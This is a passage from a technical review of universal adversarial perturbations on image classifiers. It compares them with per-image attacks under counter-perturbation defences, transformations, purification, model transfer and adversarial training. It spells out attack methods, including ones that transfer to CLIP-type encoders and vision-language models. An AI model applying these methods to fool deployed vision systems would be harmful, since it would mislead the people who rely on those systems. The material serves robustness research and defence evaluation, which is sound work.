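AT-UAP limits the universal perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the counter-perturbation in the $\ell_2$ norm. A linear model makes the two budgets comparable. With weights $w$, the universal perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The best counter-perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ is $-r\,w/\|w\|_2$, which moves the score back by $r\|w\|_2$. The share of the shift that it restores is

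$$\frac{r\,\|w\|_2}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

If all $d$ weights have the same size, $\|w\|_1=\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$ and the share becomes $r/(\varepsilon\sqrt d)$. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. With $\varepsilon=10/255$, cancelling the whole shift takes a perturbation of length about 15.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Li and colleagues used a length limit of 4 with photographs. A perturbation of that length restores about 26% of the shift if the limit is on the 0-to-1 scale, but only 0.1% if it is on the 0-to-255 scale.

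Equal weights are the hardest case for the counter-perturbation, because with unequal weights it can put most of its $\ell_2$ length into the values with the largest weights. The table gives the lengths for other weights, again on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Weights | Length for full cancellation | Share restored by a length of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of equal size | 15.2 | 26% |
| Normally distributed around zero | 12.1 | 33% |
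| Equal on 10% of values, zero elsewhere | 4.8 | 83% |
| Equal on 1% of values, zero elsewhere | 1.5 | 100% |

A counter-perturbation can restore the correct label without fully cancelling the universal perturbation. In the cat-and-dog model, reversing 26% of the universal pattern's shift leaves the dogs with scores between 1.4 and 5.4, so the model still labels them all cats. It labels the first dogs correctly again when 40% of the shift is reversed, and the last at 80%. In a model with equal weights and the dimensions of a photograph, this takes counter-perturbations with lengths of about 6.1 and 12.2, respectively.

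Random noise of length 15.2 would typically shift the score by only about 1/388 as much as the universal perturbation does.

In a linear model, the best instance-specific perturbation is the same pattern as the universal one, so the two are equally easy to undo. Any difference in how easily they can be undone in deep networks must come from nonlinearity.

Nonlinearity could also make a universal perturbation much easier to undo. In the linear model, every part of the pattern pushes the image further past the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' estimates for CaffeNet imply that a clean photograph is typically about 0.2 from the nearest boundary, on the 0-to-1 scale. If a photograph with a universal perturbation were equally close to its correct class, a counter-perturbation of length about 0.2 would be enough to undo the universal one, which is far less than the linear calculation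 suggests.

A network's confidence is a poor measure of an image's distance from the decision boundary, since small instance-specific perturbations regularly overturn confident predictions on clean photographs. The networks' high confidence on Zhang and colleagues' targeted examples is therefore weak evidence that those images are further from the boundary.

### Attacking every class at once

A defence applied at test time has less information than was used to compute the counter-perturbations above. It receives $x+\delta$, but not the clean image, the perturbation or the correct label. It can respond to the altered image, but it can't directly push the prediction towards the correct class.

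Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) propose Hedge Defense in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. It computes a counter-perturbation without a label, taking 20 gradient steps to raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all classes. In their main tests, the defensive perturbation had the same $\ell_\infty$ bound as the attack, 8 levels out of 255.

The method depends on adversarial training, which makes the network's output for the correct class change slowly near each training image while the outputs for wrong classes remain more sensitive. When the defence attacks all classes together, the outputs for the wrong classes should therefore fall more.

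They tested nine instance-specific attacks. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. DeepFool and FAB look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while PGD and C&W try to raise the network's loss as far as the bound allows. The noise has the same $\ell_\infty$ bound as Hedge Defense.

| Network and attack | No counter-perturbation | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
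|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 55.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Adversarially trained, C&W | 54.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 58.2% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarially trained, FAB | 53.6% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary, PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, C&W | 0.0% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary, DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary, FAB | 0.0% | 84.4% | 84.3% |

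These perturbations are all instance-specific, but their resistance varies widely. On the ordinary network, noise undoes most of the FAB perturbations but none of the PGD ones. Wu and colleagues explain that FAB and DeepFool leave the image just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back across.

The same could be true of universal perturbations. The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adds only enough to move each image across the boundary, while the targeted method of Zhang and colleagues continues until the target class leads by 10 logits. If one pattern resisted better than the other, the reason might be how far it moves the images rather than its universality.

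The PGD result for the ordinary network also undermines the premise that instance-specific perturbations are easy to destroy. Hedge Defense had the same bound as the attack and restored no correct labels. A universal perturbation's survival under this defence would therefore not be evidence that it was especially resistant.

A two-class linear model helps explain why the defence can fail. If $s$ is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit and $\sigma$ is the function that turns $s$ into the probability of "cat", the sum of the two losses is

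$$-\log\sigma(s)-\log\sigma(-s).$$

This sum grows as $s$ moves away from zero in either direction, so raising it strengthens the model's current prediction. If a universal perturbation has made the model classify a dog as a cat, Hedge Defense makes the model more certain of "cat". Wu and colleagues' worked example avoids this by assuming that the wrong class has a much steeper slope than the correct one, as adversarial training is supposed to ensure.

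Wu and colleagues also tried attacking the predicted label directly. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 8,492 clean test images, and PGD made it misclassify 2,908 of them. A second PGD attack, against the wrong label, changed the prediction for 2,889 of these and restored the correct label for 1,928 (66% of the 2,908). The second attack did not use the correct label, so a counter-perturbation aimed at that label might have restored more.

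However, the second attack also changed the prediction for 2,551 of the 5,584 images on which the first attack had failed. A defender who doesn't know which predictions are wrong would lose more correct labels this way than they regain. Hedge Defense avoids most of this damage, lowering the same network's accuracy on clean images only from 84.9% to 84.0%.

### Reinforcing the predicted label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, also perturb every input, but towards the label the network already predicts. The method takes two steps along the sign of the gradient, each usually of size 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. It does not limit the total change, so the two steps can change a pixel value by about 76 levels out of 255, almost ten times the attack's limit of 8.

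This is nearly the same operation as AT-UAP's inner step, except that the defence acts on an image that may already carry a universal perturbation. If that perturbation has changed the prediction from "parrot" to "sea lion", the defence will strengthen the "sea lion" prediction.

Alfarra and colleagues concede that any perturbation fooling the original classifier also fools the defended one. This applies to universal perturbations too, although their main experiments don't include them. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation on the undefended network and use it unchanged against the defended one.

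The defence nevertheless appeared to work well. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from 60.5% to 79.2%. The attacks had access to the defended classifier and its gradients but were not designed specifically for this defence. The defence makes the classifier so confident that an attacker can no longer tell which small changes help. That can hinder the search for a perturbation without undoing one that already exists.

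### When the attacker knows the defence

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested both methods and seven others. They assumed the attacker knows the defence and has full access to the network. Their main evaluation again used perturbations fitted to single images.

The defence of Alfarra and colleagues raises the network's confidence, which does not affect RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. Under RayS, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. PGD-style perturbations computed on the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

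Hedge Defense took more work to attack because it starts from random noise and takes many steps. Croce and colleagues computed the attack using a five-step version of the defence and averaged gradients over several random starts. They then tested the perturbations against the full 20-step defence. The table gives the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks, each tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both the attack that ignored the defence and the one that accounted for it.

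| Network | No defence | Hedge Defense, attacker ignores it | Hedge Defense, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Middle | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Weakest | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The defence gained 3 to 9 percentage points against attackers who ignored it and essentially nothing against those who planned for it. So an instance-specific perturbation can resist this kind of counter-perturbation if the attacker accounts for it from the start. AT-UAP gives universal perturbations a similar advantage during training, so it would be unfair to compare them only with instance-specific perturbations computed without accounting for a counter-perturbation.

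Wu and colleagues had tried a defence-aware attack on the network in the middle row. It lowered the accuracy of Hedge Defense only from 66.4% to 65.8%, so they thought the defence had largely held up. The much lower figure from Croce and colleagues suggests that the attack by Wu and colleagues was too weak. A failed attempt to undo a universal perturbation could likewise be misleading, because the optimiser may have missed a counter-perturbation that exists.

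Their attack also became less effective against the undefended network, whose accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.1%. Preparing an attack for a counter-perturbation can thus weaken it on ordinary images, although this did not happen with AT-UAP.

An attacker who knows the defence would need less computation to exploit that knowledge with a universal perturbation than with a separate perturbation for each image. The attacker would have to include the defence only while computing the universal perturbation, and could then add that perturbation to any number of images without recomputing it. The defender has to compute a new counter-perturbation for every input. Croce and colleagues measured this at 46 times the normal classification time for Hedge Defense and 8 times for the method of Alfarra and colleagues.

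### Specifying a direct test

None of these defence papers includes universal perturbations in its main experiments, so they don't provide the missing measurement for AT-UAP. The defence tests in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* cover compression and purification, so they don't provide it either.

A direct test could start with 5,000 ImageNet validation images that the network classifies correctly. It should use both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, because Hedge Defense behaved so differently on the two. For each network, one would compute three kinds of perturbation under the usual limit of 10 levels:

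- a universal perturbation optimised on clean photographs
- a universal perturbation from AT-UAP
- a separate PGD perturbation for each image

The claim about universal perturbations requires a comparison with PGD perturbations. These should target the label that the ordinary universal perturbation produces on the same image, and PGD should stop once that label has the same lead in logits. Otherwise, a difference in resistance might only mean that one attack pushed the image further past the decision boundary. The AT-UAP pattern can't be adjusted for each image, so one would compare it on images where its lead is similar. A further set of PGD perturbations, optimized to withstand the counter-perturbation, would match AT-UAP's training.

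One would then add counter-perturbations of several kinds.

| Counter-perturbation | How to compute it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | From the attacked image, towards the correct label | Resistance to an informed opponent |
| Non-adaptive | From the clean image, towards the correct label | Resistance to the kind used in AT-UAP's training |
| Label-free | From the attacked image, with Hedge Defense | Resistance to a usable defence |
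| Subtraction | As a scaled copy of $-\delta$ | The upper limit on adaptive resistance |
| Wrong class | From the attacked image, towards a random third class | How easily the image moves to any class |
| Random noise | At random, with the same norm | Fragility to any disturbance |

The wrong-class control is necessary because a counter-perturbation towards the correct label is itself a targeted attack. A small perturbation can make an ordinary network predict almost anything, and that might be the only reason it classifies an attacked image of a parrot as "parrot" again. If a counter-perturbation can produce "toaster" as easily as "parrot", recovering the correct label is little evidence that the universal perturbation's features are weak.

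The budgets should run from very small to the size of full cancellation. Suitable values are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 levels in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15.2 in the $\ell_2$ norm on the 0-to-1 scale. The noise should have the same norm as the fitted perturbation it replaces. For the $\ell_2$ tests, that means scaling a random direction to the same length. For the $\ell_\infty$ tests, it means changing every value by the full allowed amount, with a random sign.

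For each budget $r$, resistance is the share of fooled images that remain misclassified:

$$R(r)=\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta+\eta_r)\ne y\ \big|\ f(x)=y,\ f(x+\delta)\ne y\big).$$

Here $\eta_r$ is the counter-perturbation for the image. One should also record how often the image keeps the label produced by the original attack. All comparisons should use the images that every compared perturbation fools. If there are at least 2,500 such images, the standard error of each share is at most one percentage point.

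The cancellation argument can be used to check the optimiser. With a budget of 10 levels, subtraction restores every correct label, so $R$ must be zero for the adaptive counter-perturbation too. If PGD doesn't find this solution, its results at smaller budgets are also unreliable. Starting one of several PGD runs from the scaled copy of $-\delta$ and keeping the best result found ensures that the adaptive result is never worse than subtraction. Croce and colleagues similarly recommend checking that attacks designed for a defence are stronger than those that ignore it.

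Suppose that at an $\ell_2$ length of 1, adaptive counter-perturbations leave 60% of images carrying the universal perturbation misclassified, and 30% of images carrying the matched PGD perturbations. That would be good evidence that universal perturbations are more resistant, provided the wrong-class control showed no similar gap. If both shares were 30%, universality would make no difference at that length. If the universal perturbation were more resistant only to non-adaptive counter-perturbations, its resistance would depend on the opponent not knowing the pattern.

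## Survival under transformations, purification and a change of model

A robust feature should also survive changes not designed to counteract it, such as a slight rotation, image compression or a switch to another network. Universal perturbations survive some of these changes much better than others, and their survival depends heavily on how the attacker optimises them.

### Rotating and shifting the pattern

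In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh consider an attacker who can't control exactly how the pattern reaches the classifier. A sticker on a camera lens may sit at a slight angle, and a radio signal is distorted on its way to the receiver. They therefore transform only the pattern, before it is combined with the image.

Let $F(u)$ be the fooling ratio of a pattern $u$, and let $\tau$ be a random transformation from a set $T$. The survival rate is the probability that the transformed pattern still fools more than a share $\gamma$ of images:

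$$R_T(u)=\mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim T}\big[F(\tau(u))>\gamma\big].$$

The transformed pattern must also stay within the size limit. A universal perturbation counts as robust if $R_T(u)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. In most tests $\gamma$ is 0.6, so a survival rate of 90% means the transformed pattern still fools the model on more than 60% of images for nine in ten random transformations.

Xu and Singh estimate this rate from a sample of $n$ transformations. The estimate is within $\psi$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\phi$ if

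$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}.$$

That takes 738 transformations when both values are 0.05. The guarantee holds for a fixed set of images and requires a known probability distribution over the transformed patterns. Xu and Singh claim the guarantee for random noise but not for rotations and similar changes.

Their algorithm, RobustUAP, builds the check into the optimisation:

1. Take a batch of images and draw random transformations.
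2. Estimate the survival rate of the current pattern on that batch, and go on to the next batch if it is high enough.
3. Otherwise, use PGD to find an addition to the pattern that raises the average loss over all the images and transformations.
4. Add it to the pattern and project the result back within the size limit.
5. After each pass, check the survival rate on the whole training set.

The strongest baseline, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), also trains on random transformations, but takes one step per batch and checks the survival rate only after each full pass over the training set. The ordinary pattern comes from the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which does not account for transformations. The table shows results for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 test images.

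| Random changes to the pattern | Ordinary, mean fooling ratio | Ordinary, survival | SGD, survival | RobustUAP, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 52.6% | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 5°, scaling and contrast up to 5%, slight brightness change | 44.9% | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Rotation up to 20° | 16.3% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Rotation up to 10° with small shifts, shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness changes | 13.6% | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

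Without any transformation, the ordinary pattern fooled the network on 95.5% of images. Shifts of at most two pixels nearly halved that rate, and moderate rotations reduced it to a small fraction. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that shifted patterns keep some effect, since even a rate of 16% is above zero.

Brightness and contrast probably contribute little to the losses. Changing a pattern's contrast by up to 5% only multiplies it by between 0.95 and 1.05, and changing its brightness adds a constant. The patterns also survive some larger changes fairly well. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary pattern had a survival rate of 68.1% under random changes of hue, compared with 5.4% under scaling by up to 20%. On ImageNet, the survival rate under mirroring was 81.3%, though the network had been fine-tuned with mirrored images. The patterns seem to depend more on the scale and orientation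 of their details than on their exact colours.

Xu and Singh report a gain of up to 23%, which is the difference of 23.3 percentage points between RobustUAP and SGD in the last two rows. Counting survival at a 60% threshold exaggerates this gain, because a modest rise in fooling ratio can put many transformed patterns above the threshold. The mean fooling ratio rose by only about 10 points, from 71.5% to 81.3% for rotation and from 64.8% to 75.3% for the combination. RobustUAP also ran almost four times as long as SGD. With equal computing time, its lead in survival fell to 3 points for rotation and 9 for the combination, although SGD levelled off at about 65% on the combination even when it ran longer.

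### Robustness that has to be optimised

Ordinary universal perturbations, which are optimised over many photographs but not over rotations, do not survive a small rotation. The ones that do survive were optimised over rotations as well. Averaging over photographs makes a perturbation work on new photographs, but it doesn't make the perturbation work at new angles.

Patterns trained on one kind of transformation often fail under another. A pattern trained on simulated fog had a survival rate of 95.2% under fog, 3.9% under JPEG compression and 0.1% under the combination of geometric changes. Training on a broad mixture of colour, spatial and frequency changes gave a survival rate of at least 58.3% under every kind of change tested. Sufficiently varied training can therefore make a pattern robust to changes that were not used in training.

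Making a universal perturbation robust to transformations only slightly lowers its fooling rate. The RobustUAP pattern for the hardest combination of transformations fooled the network on 91.3% of images when no transformation was applied, only 4 points less than the ordinary pattern. Some patterns within the same size limit are therefore robust, but ordinary optimisation doesn't select for robustness, which is evidence against calling universal perturbations robust as a class.

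Xu and Singh's test leaves out the patterns for which the claim of natural robustness is most plausible, the strongly dominant ones of Zhang, Benz and colleagues. The original algorithm stops adding to the pattern once an image has crossed the decision boundary, so its patterns may be easier to disrupt. The test also leaves out instance-specific perturbations, because the attacker doesn't know the image in advance, so the results don't show whether universal or instance-specific perturbations are more fragile.

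They did run one test in which the transformation acts on the finished image, photograph and pattern together. The ordinary pattern then changed 75.6% of labels, compared with 91.7% for the robust one. The first figure looks like strong evidence of survival, but it is hard to interpret. Rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing are linear in the pixel values, so

$$\tau(x+u)=\tau(x)+\tau(u).$$

The network receives the same transformed pattern as before, and the main difference is that the photograph is transformed too. The transformed pattern changed 13.6% of labels on upright photographs, so most of the increase to 75.6% must come from transforming the photographs, which either changes labels by itself or makes the network easier to fool. Xu and Singh likewise explain that such transformations lower the network's accuracy, which helps the attacker. They give no figure for transformed photographs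 without a pattern, which would show how much of the increase comes from the transformations alone.

A test with real radio equipment gave results consistent with the main ones. It targeted FIRE, a system that uses a neural network to predict how a base station's signals will reach a phone. The robust pattern lowered the quality of the predicted channel by a median of 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for the ordinary universal perturbation and 1.84 for random noise. Xu and Singh also cite earlier wireless research in which subtracting the perturbation was a highly effective defense against a single fixed pattern, as one would expect from the cancellation argument.

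### Compression and purification

Defences that clean up an image are a harder test because they are designed to remove perturbations in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their method, DM-UAP, which alters both images and network weights during training, against three such defences. JPEG compression discards fine detail. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network trained to make the perceptual features of an attacked image match those of the clean one. DiffPure adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

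The table gives average fooling ratios over five networks, with SPGD as the plain baseline. The first row shows each method's result on its source network with 10,000 training images. The defence tests appear to use the same setting, since all three patterns still fooled AlexNet on more than 91% of images after compression.

| Defence | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
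| JPEG | 67.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| NRP | 49.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

JPEG compression increases the lead of SGA and DM-UAP over the plain method from 3 or 4 points to 11 or 12. Their patterns seem to rely less on detail that compression removes. SGA gets most of this benefit by training on unaltered photographs, so the benefit doesn't require training against counter-perturbations. The three methods are almost equal under the two purifiers.

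It would be a mistake to read the last row as showing that more than a third of the attacks survive diffusion purification. The fooling ratio counts every changed label, including those that the purifier would have changed on an unperturbed image. Suppose purification alone changes a share $c$ of labels, and all of those count as fooled. The pattern is then responsible for the rest, which as a share of the remaining images is

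$$\frac{F-c}{1-c}.$$

With $F=37.8\%$, this share is 31% if the purifier alone changes 10% of labels, but 11% if it changes 30%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't report $c$, so the table doesn't show whether the pattern partly survives or almost disappears.

The individual results suggest that the purifier itself causes many of the label changes. All 15 combinations of network and method lie between 36.0% and 41.0% under DiffPure, but they range from 42.6% to 93.0% under JPEG. If the patterns still had much effect, the DiffPure results should differ more. This explanation isn't entirely satisfactory, because a weak network such as AlexNet should also change more labels than ResNet-152 when the purifier alters an image, and it doesn't.

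On CIFAR-10, Xu and Singh found much lower rates after DiffPure. When random transformations were added to DiffPure, their robust pattern changed 7.6% of labels and the ordinary one changed 0.0%. The 0.0% is surprisingly low, because DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, and that noise should change a few labels even without an attack. Still, these results give no reason to think that ordinary universal perturbations withstand diffusion purification.

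Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave AT-UAP and instance-specific perturbations out of their defence table. They include AT-UAP in their other main comparisons, so they had working patterns to test. A useful version of the experiment would add both, along with clean images, and count how often purification restores the correct label.

### AT-UAP on networks it was not computed for

Li and colleagues do test their AT-UAP patterns on other networks. The table gives the fooling ratios for patterns made with photographs, with a row for each network used to compute a pattern and a column for each network it was tested on.

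| Source | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.0% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 57.7% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.9% | 90.8% | 78.7% | 76.0% | 54.5% |
| VGG-16 | 45.6% | 53.6% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 47.2% |
| VGG-19 | 46.0% | 52.6% | 93.5% | 97.6% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.3% | 61.3% | 81.9% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

The fooling ratio averages 60.4% over the 20 pairs of different networks, compared with 94.9% on the source networks. The two VGG networks, which have nearly the same design, account for the highest values. Li and colleagues describe the ratios on other networks as considerable and consistent with their claim that the patterns are more robust. But the table includes no other method, so we can't conclude from it that AT-UAP caused the transfer. Patterns made without photographs transferred almost as well, at 59.3%, though they were 7 points weaker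 on their source networks.

In the rerun by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the averages over the same 20 pairs with 10,000 images are 56.1% for SPGD, 57.7% for AT-UAP, 61.2% for SGA and 64.3% for DM-UAP. AT-UAP's small lead over SPGD, the plain method, comes entirely from GoogLeNet as the source, where SPGD was unusually weak. For the other four sources, AT-UAP averages 55.7% and SPGD 55.9%. If survival on a new network is a sign of robustness, training against counter-perturbations added almost no robustness in this test.

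The results are more favourable when the source is a vision transformer and the targets are the same five convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates them to one another by attention. Averaged over four transformers, the fooling ratios are 33.6% for SPGD, 40.9% for SGA, 44.9% for AT-UAP and 49.3% for DM-UAP. AT-UAP beats SGA for all four. Altered training images therefore seem to help a pattern transfer between very different designs in a way that better gradients alone do not.

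### Changing a label and producing a chosen one

Li and colleagues measure transfer differently from Park and colleagues, who found that targeted universal perturbations transfer less well than instance-specific ones. Li and colleagues count any changed label on the new network, while Park and colleagues count only the target class, so the two results need not conflict.

Suppose an attacker computes both kinds of perturbation on one network, with "bird" as the target, and adds them to 100 images for a second network. The universal pattern changes 60 labels, 5 of them to "bird". The instance-specific perturbations change 30 labels, 15 of them to "bird". The universal pattern therefore has twice the fooling ratio but a third of the attack success rate. It would be disrupting features that both networks use while adding little that the second network recognises as evidence for a bird.

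The number of classes also matters. Li and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a change from one breed of dog to another counts as fooling, but the same change would not alter the label under the ten broad classes that Park and colleagues used. Neither group reports both measures for both kinds of perturbation, so the apparent contradiction may only reflect a difference in scoring.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) is harder to reconcile with Park and colleagues because it also studies targeted attacks. It compares a plain iterative attack with DTMI, which also varies the input during optimisation. DTMI's perturbations reach the target class on other networks more often and make the features of different images more alike. The paper concludes that perturbations with high targeted transferability have more dominant features and are more universal.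 This could be true among instance-specific perturbations even if fully universal ones transfer poorly. Comparing two attacks also can't establish that universality causes the better transfer, since whatever makes DTMI's perturbations less dependent on one network might also make them less dependent on one image.

Transfer is weak evidence of robust features. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports that a universal perturbation computed on a pre-trained network also fools the network after fine-tuning for a new task, and interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning passes on non-robust features. Li and colleagues interpret survival on a different network as a sign of a robust pattern. Transfer can fit either interpretation because networks can share non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argued.

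### Self-supervised encoders and CLIP

Fine-tuning has become more important for attackers as more systems share the same pre-trained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. Many encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabeled images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) calls attacks on them "downstream-agnostic" because the attacker doesn't need to know what task the encoder will later be used for. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) studies the targeted version of these attacks.

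*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one on ImageNet, mainly using the ResNet-50 design. Relative to each model's original accuracy, universal perturbations reduced the accuracy of the supervised model and the self-supervised SwAV by 50%, but that of MoCoV3, the most robust model, by only 38%. Instance-specific attacks did more damage, reducing MoCoV3's accuracy by 54%, as one would expect if both kinds of perturbation have similar limits. The comparison doesn't show how either kind withstands the other.

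An encoder's training method greatly affects its robustness to universal perturbations. Under these perturbations, the first version of MoCo lost 77% of its accuracy, the second lost 39% and the third lost 36% (this MoCoV3 figure differs slightly from the one above). Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from the first version to the second to extra layers between the encoder and its training objective, though the second version also used stronger image augmentation. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that universal perturbations exploit features that every accurate network must use. SwAV was slightly more accurate than MoCoV3 on clean images (75.3% against 74.6%), but it lost considerably more accuracy under the perturbations.

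*X-Transfer Attacks* goes furthest in making one perturbation survive a change of model. It aims at encoders of the CLIP type and at the larger vision-language models built on them. For an image encoder $f_I$, the untargeted attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_I(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two feature vectors. It needs no labels, and it pushes each image's features away from where they were. The targeted version instead pulls the features towards those of a text that the attacker chooses. The limit is 12 brightness levels.

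The attacker optimises over a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, using only a quarter of them at each step. A selection rule favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried:

$$\text{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of the loss on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The resulting patterns work on encoders outside the pool, on other datasets, and on tasks such as image retrieval, captioning and answering questions about a picture. They transfer better as the pool grows, and the exact selection rule matters less. Optimising over a variety of models makes a pattern more robust to a change of model, just as optimising over rotations makes it more robust to rotation.

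Success on these models again depends on how it is defined. *VisInject* (2026) distinguishes disrupting a vision-language model's answer from injecting chosen content into it. Its attack uses AnyAttack, a published generator that turns an image into faint noise, limited to 16 levels, that can be added to any other photograph. AnyAttack lets the attacker choose the image that the noise should imitate but has no built-in way to encode a particular phrase for the model to produce.

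## What adversarial training reveals about the two kinds of perturbation

Networks trained against strong instance-specific perturbations also resist universal ones, but networks trained against universal perturbations remain largely vulnerable to instance-specific ones. The first result suggests that the two kinds of perturbation do not exploit entirely different features, because if they did, a network trained to resist one kind should remain vulnerable to the other. Adversarial training can test this because it changes the network itself, whereas the test-time defences only alter each input.

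Much of this asymmetry follows from the definitions, because under equal bounds the universal loss never exceeds the instance-specific loss. Training that lowers the instance-specific loss far enough must therefore protect against universal perturbations, whichever features they exploit. Lowering the universal loss does not guarantee protection against instance-specific perturbations.

One fixed pattern can make the cat-and-dog model classify every dog as a cat or every cat as a dog, but not both, so accuracy on balanced classes stays at 50%. An attacker who chooses the pattern's sign for each image reduces accuracy to zero. Both attacks use the same weights, so the difference in accuracy is not evidence that they exploit different features.

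A network could learn to resist universal perturbations while every image stays just as easy to fool with a perturbation made for it. This would happen if the vulnerable directions differed so much from image to image that no single perturbation worked on many of them. In the geometric explanation, training would scatter the boundary normals without moving the boundary away from the images. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that universal training gives any protection against instance-specific attacks, so whether it does is the most informative question.

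### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues train the weights $w$ against a single shared perturbation:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, so that each image gets its own perturbation. Solving the universal problem afresh after every change to the weights would take too long, so they update the two together:

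1. Add the current $\delta$ to a batch of images and update the weights to lower the loss.
2. Average the gradient with respect to $\delta$ over the batch, and add $\varepsilon$ times its sign to $\delta$.
3. Clip $\delta$ to the bound and keep it for the next batch.

This training takes about twice as long as training without an attack. The pattern changes quickly, because two updates can move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other.

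The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the PGD attack takes 20 steps. Both attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image.

| Training | Clean | Universal | One-step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Against one-step perturbations | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
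| Against PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | – | 2.6% |

PGD training protects well against universal perturbations, which lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about 1 point. The universally trained networks are more accurate than it under the universal attack mainly because they are more accurate on unperturbed inputs.

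The one-step network was trained against instance-specific perturbations, but it fails completely against PGD, so it never learned to resist strong ones. Its 51.0% accuracy under the universal attack is therefore not a clear counterexample, because a weak attack during training can lead to a poor result. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) provides another example. Standard and universal adversarial training both improved robustness to faint universal perturbations, but neither improved robustness to universal patches, even when the networks were trained against them.

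The two universally trained networks do almost equally well under the universal attack, but under PGD one classifies 17.2% of images correctly and the other, trained with Adam updates, only 2.6%. Resistance to universal perturbations is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to instance-specific ones. The Adam-trained network is close to the extreme case in which every image can easily be perturbed to fool the network, but no single perturbation works on many images.

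The 17.2% accuracy still suggests that the two attacks exploit some of the same features, because the definitions allowed it to be zero. A stronger attack than 20-step PGD might lower the figure, but two other results also suggest an overlap. PGD perturbations computed on the universally trained network reduced the one-step network's accuracy to 22.7%, compared with 53.9% for those computed on the ordinary network. Springer and colleagues found a similar improvement in transfer when the source network was slightly robust. Shafahi and colleagues also computed instance-specific perturbations of up to 30 levels, large enough to see. On the ordinary network many looked like random noise, but on the universally trained one they often gave the image recognisable traits of another class. Universal training seems to have made the network rely less on some of the non-robust features that instance-specific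 attacks use.

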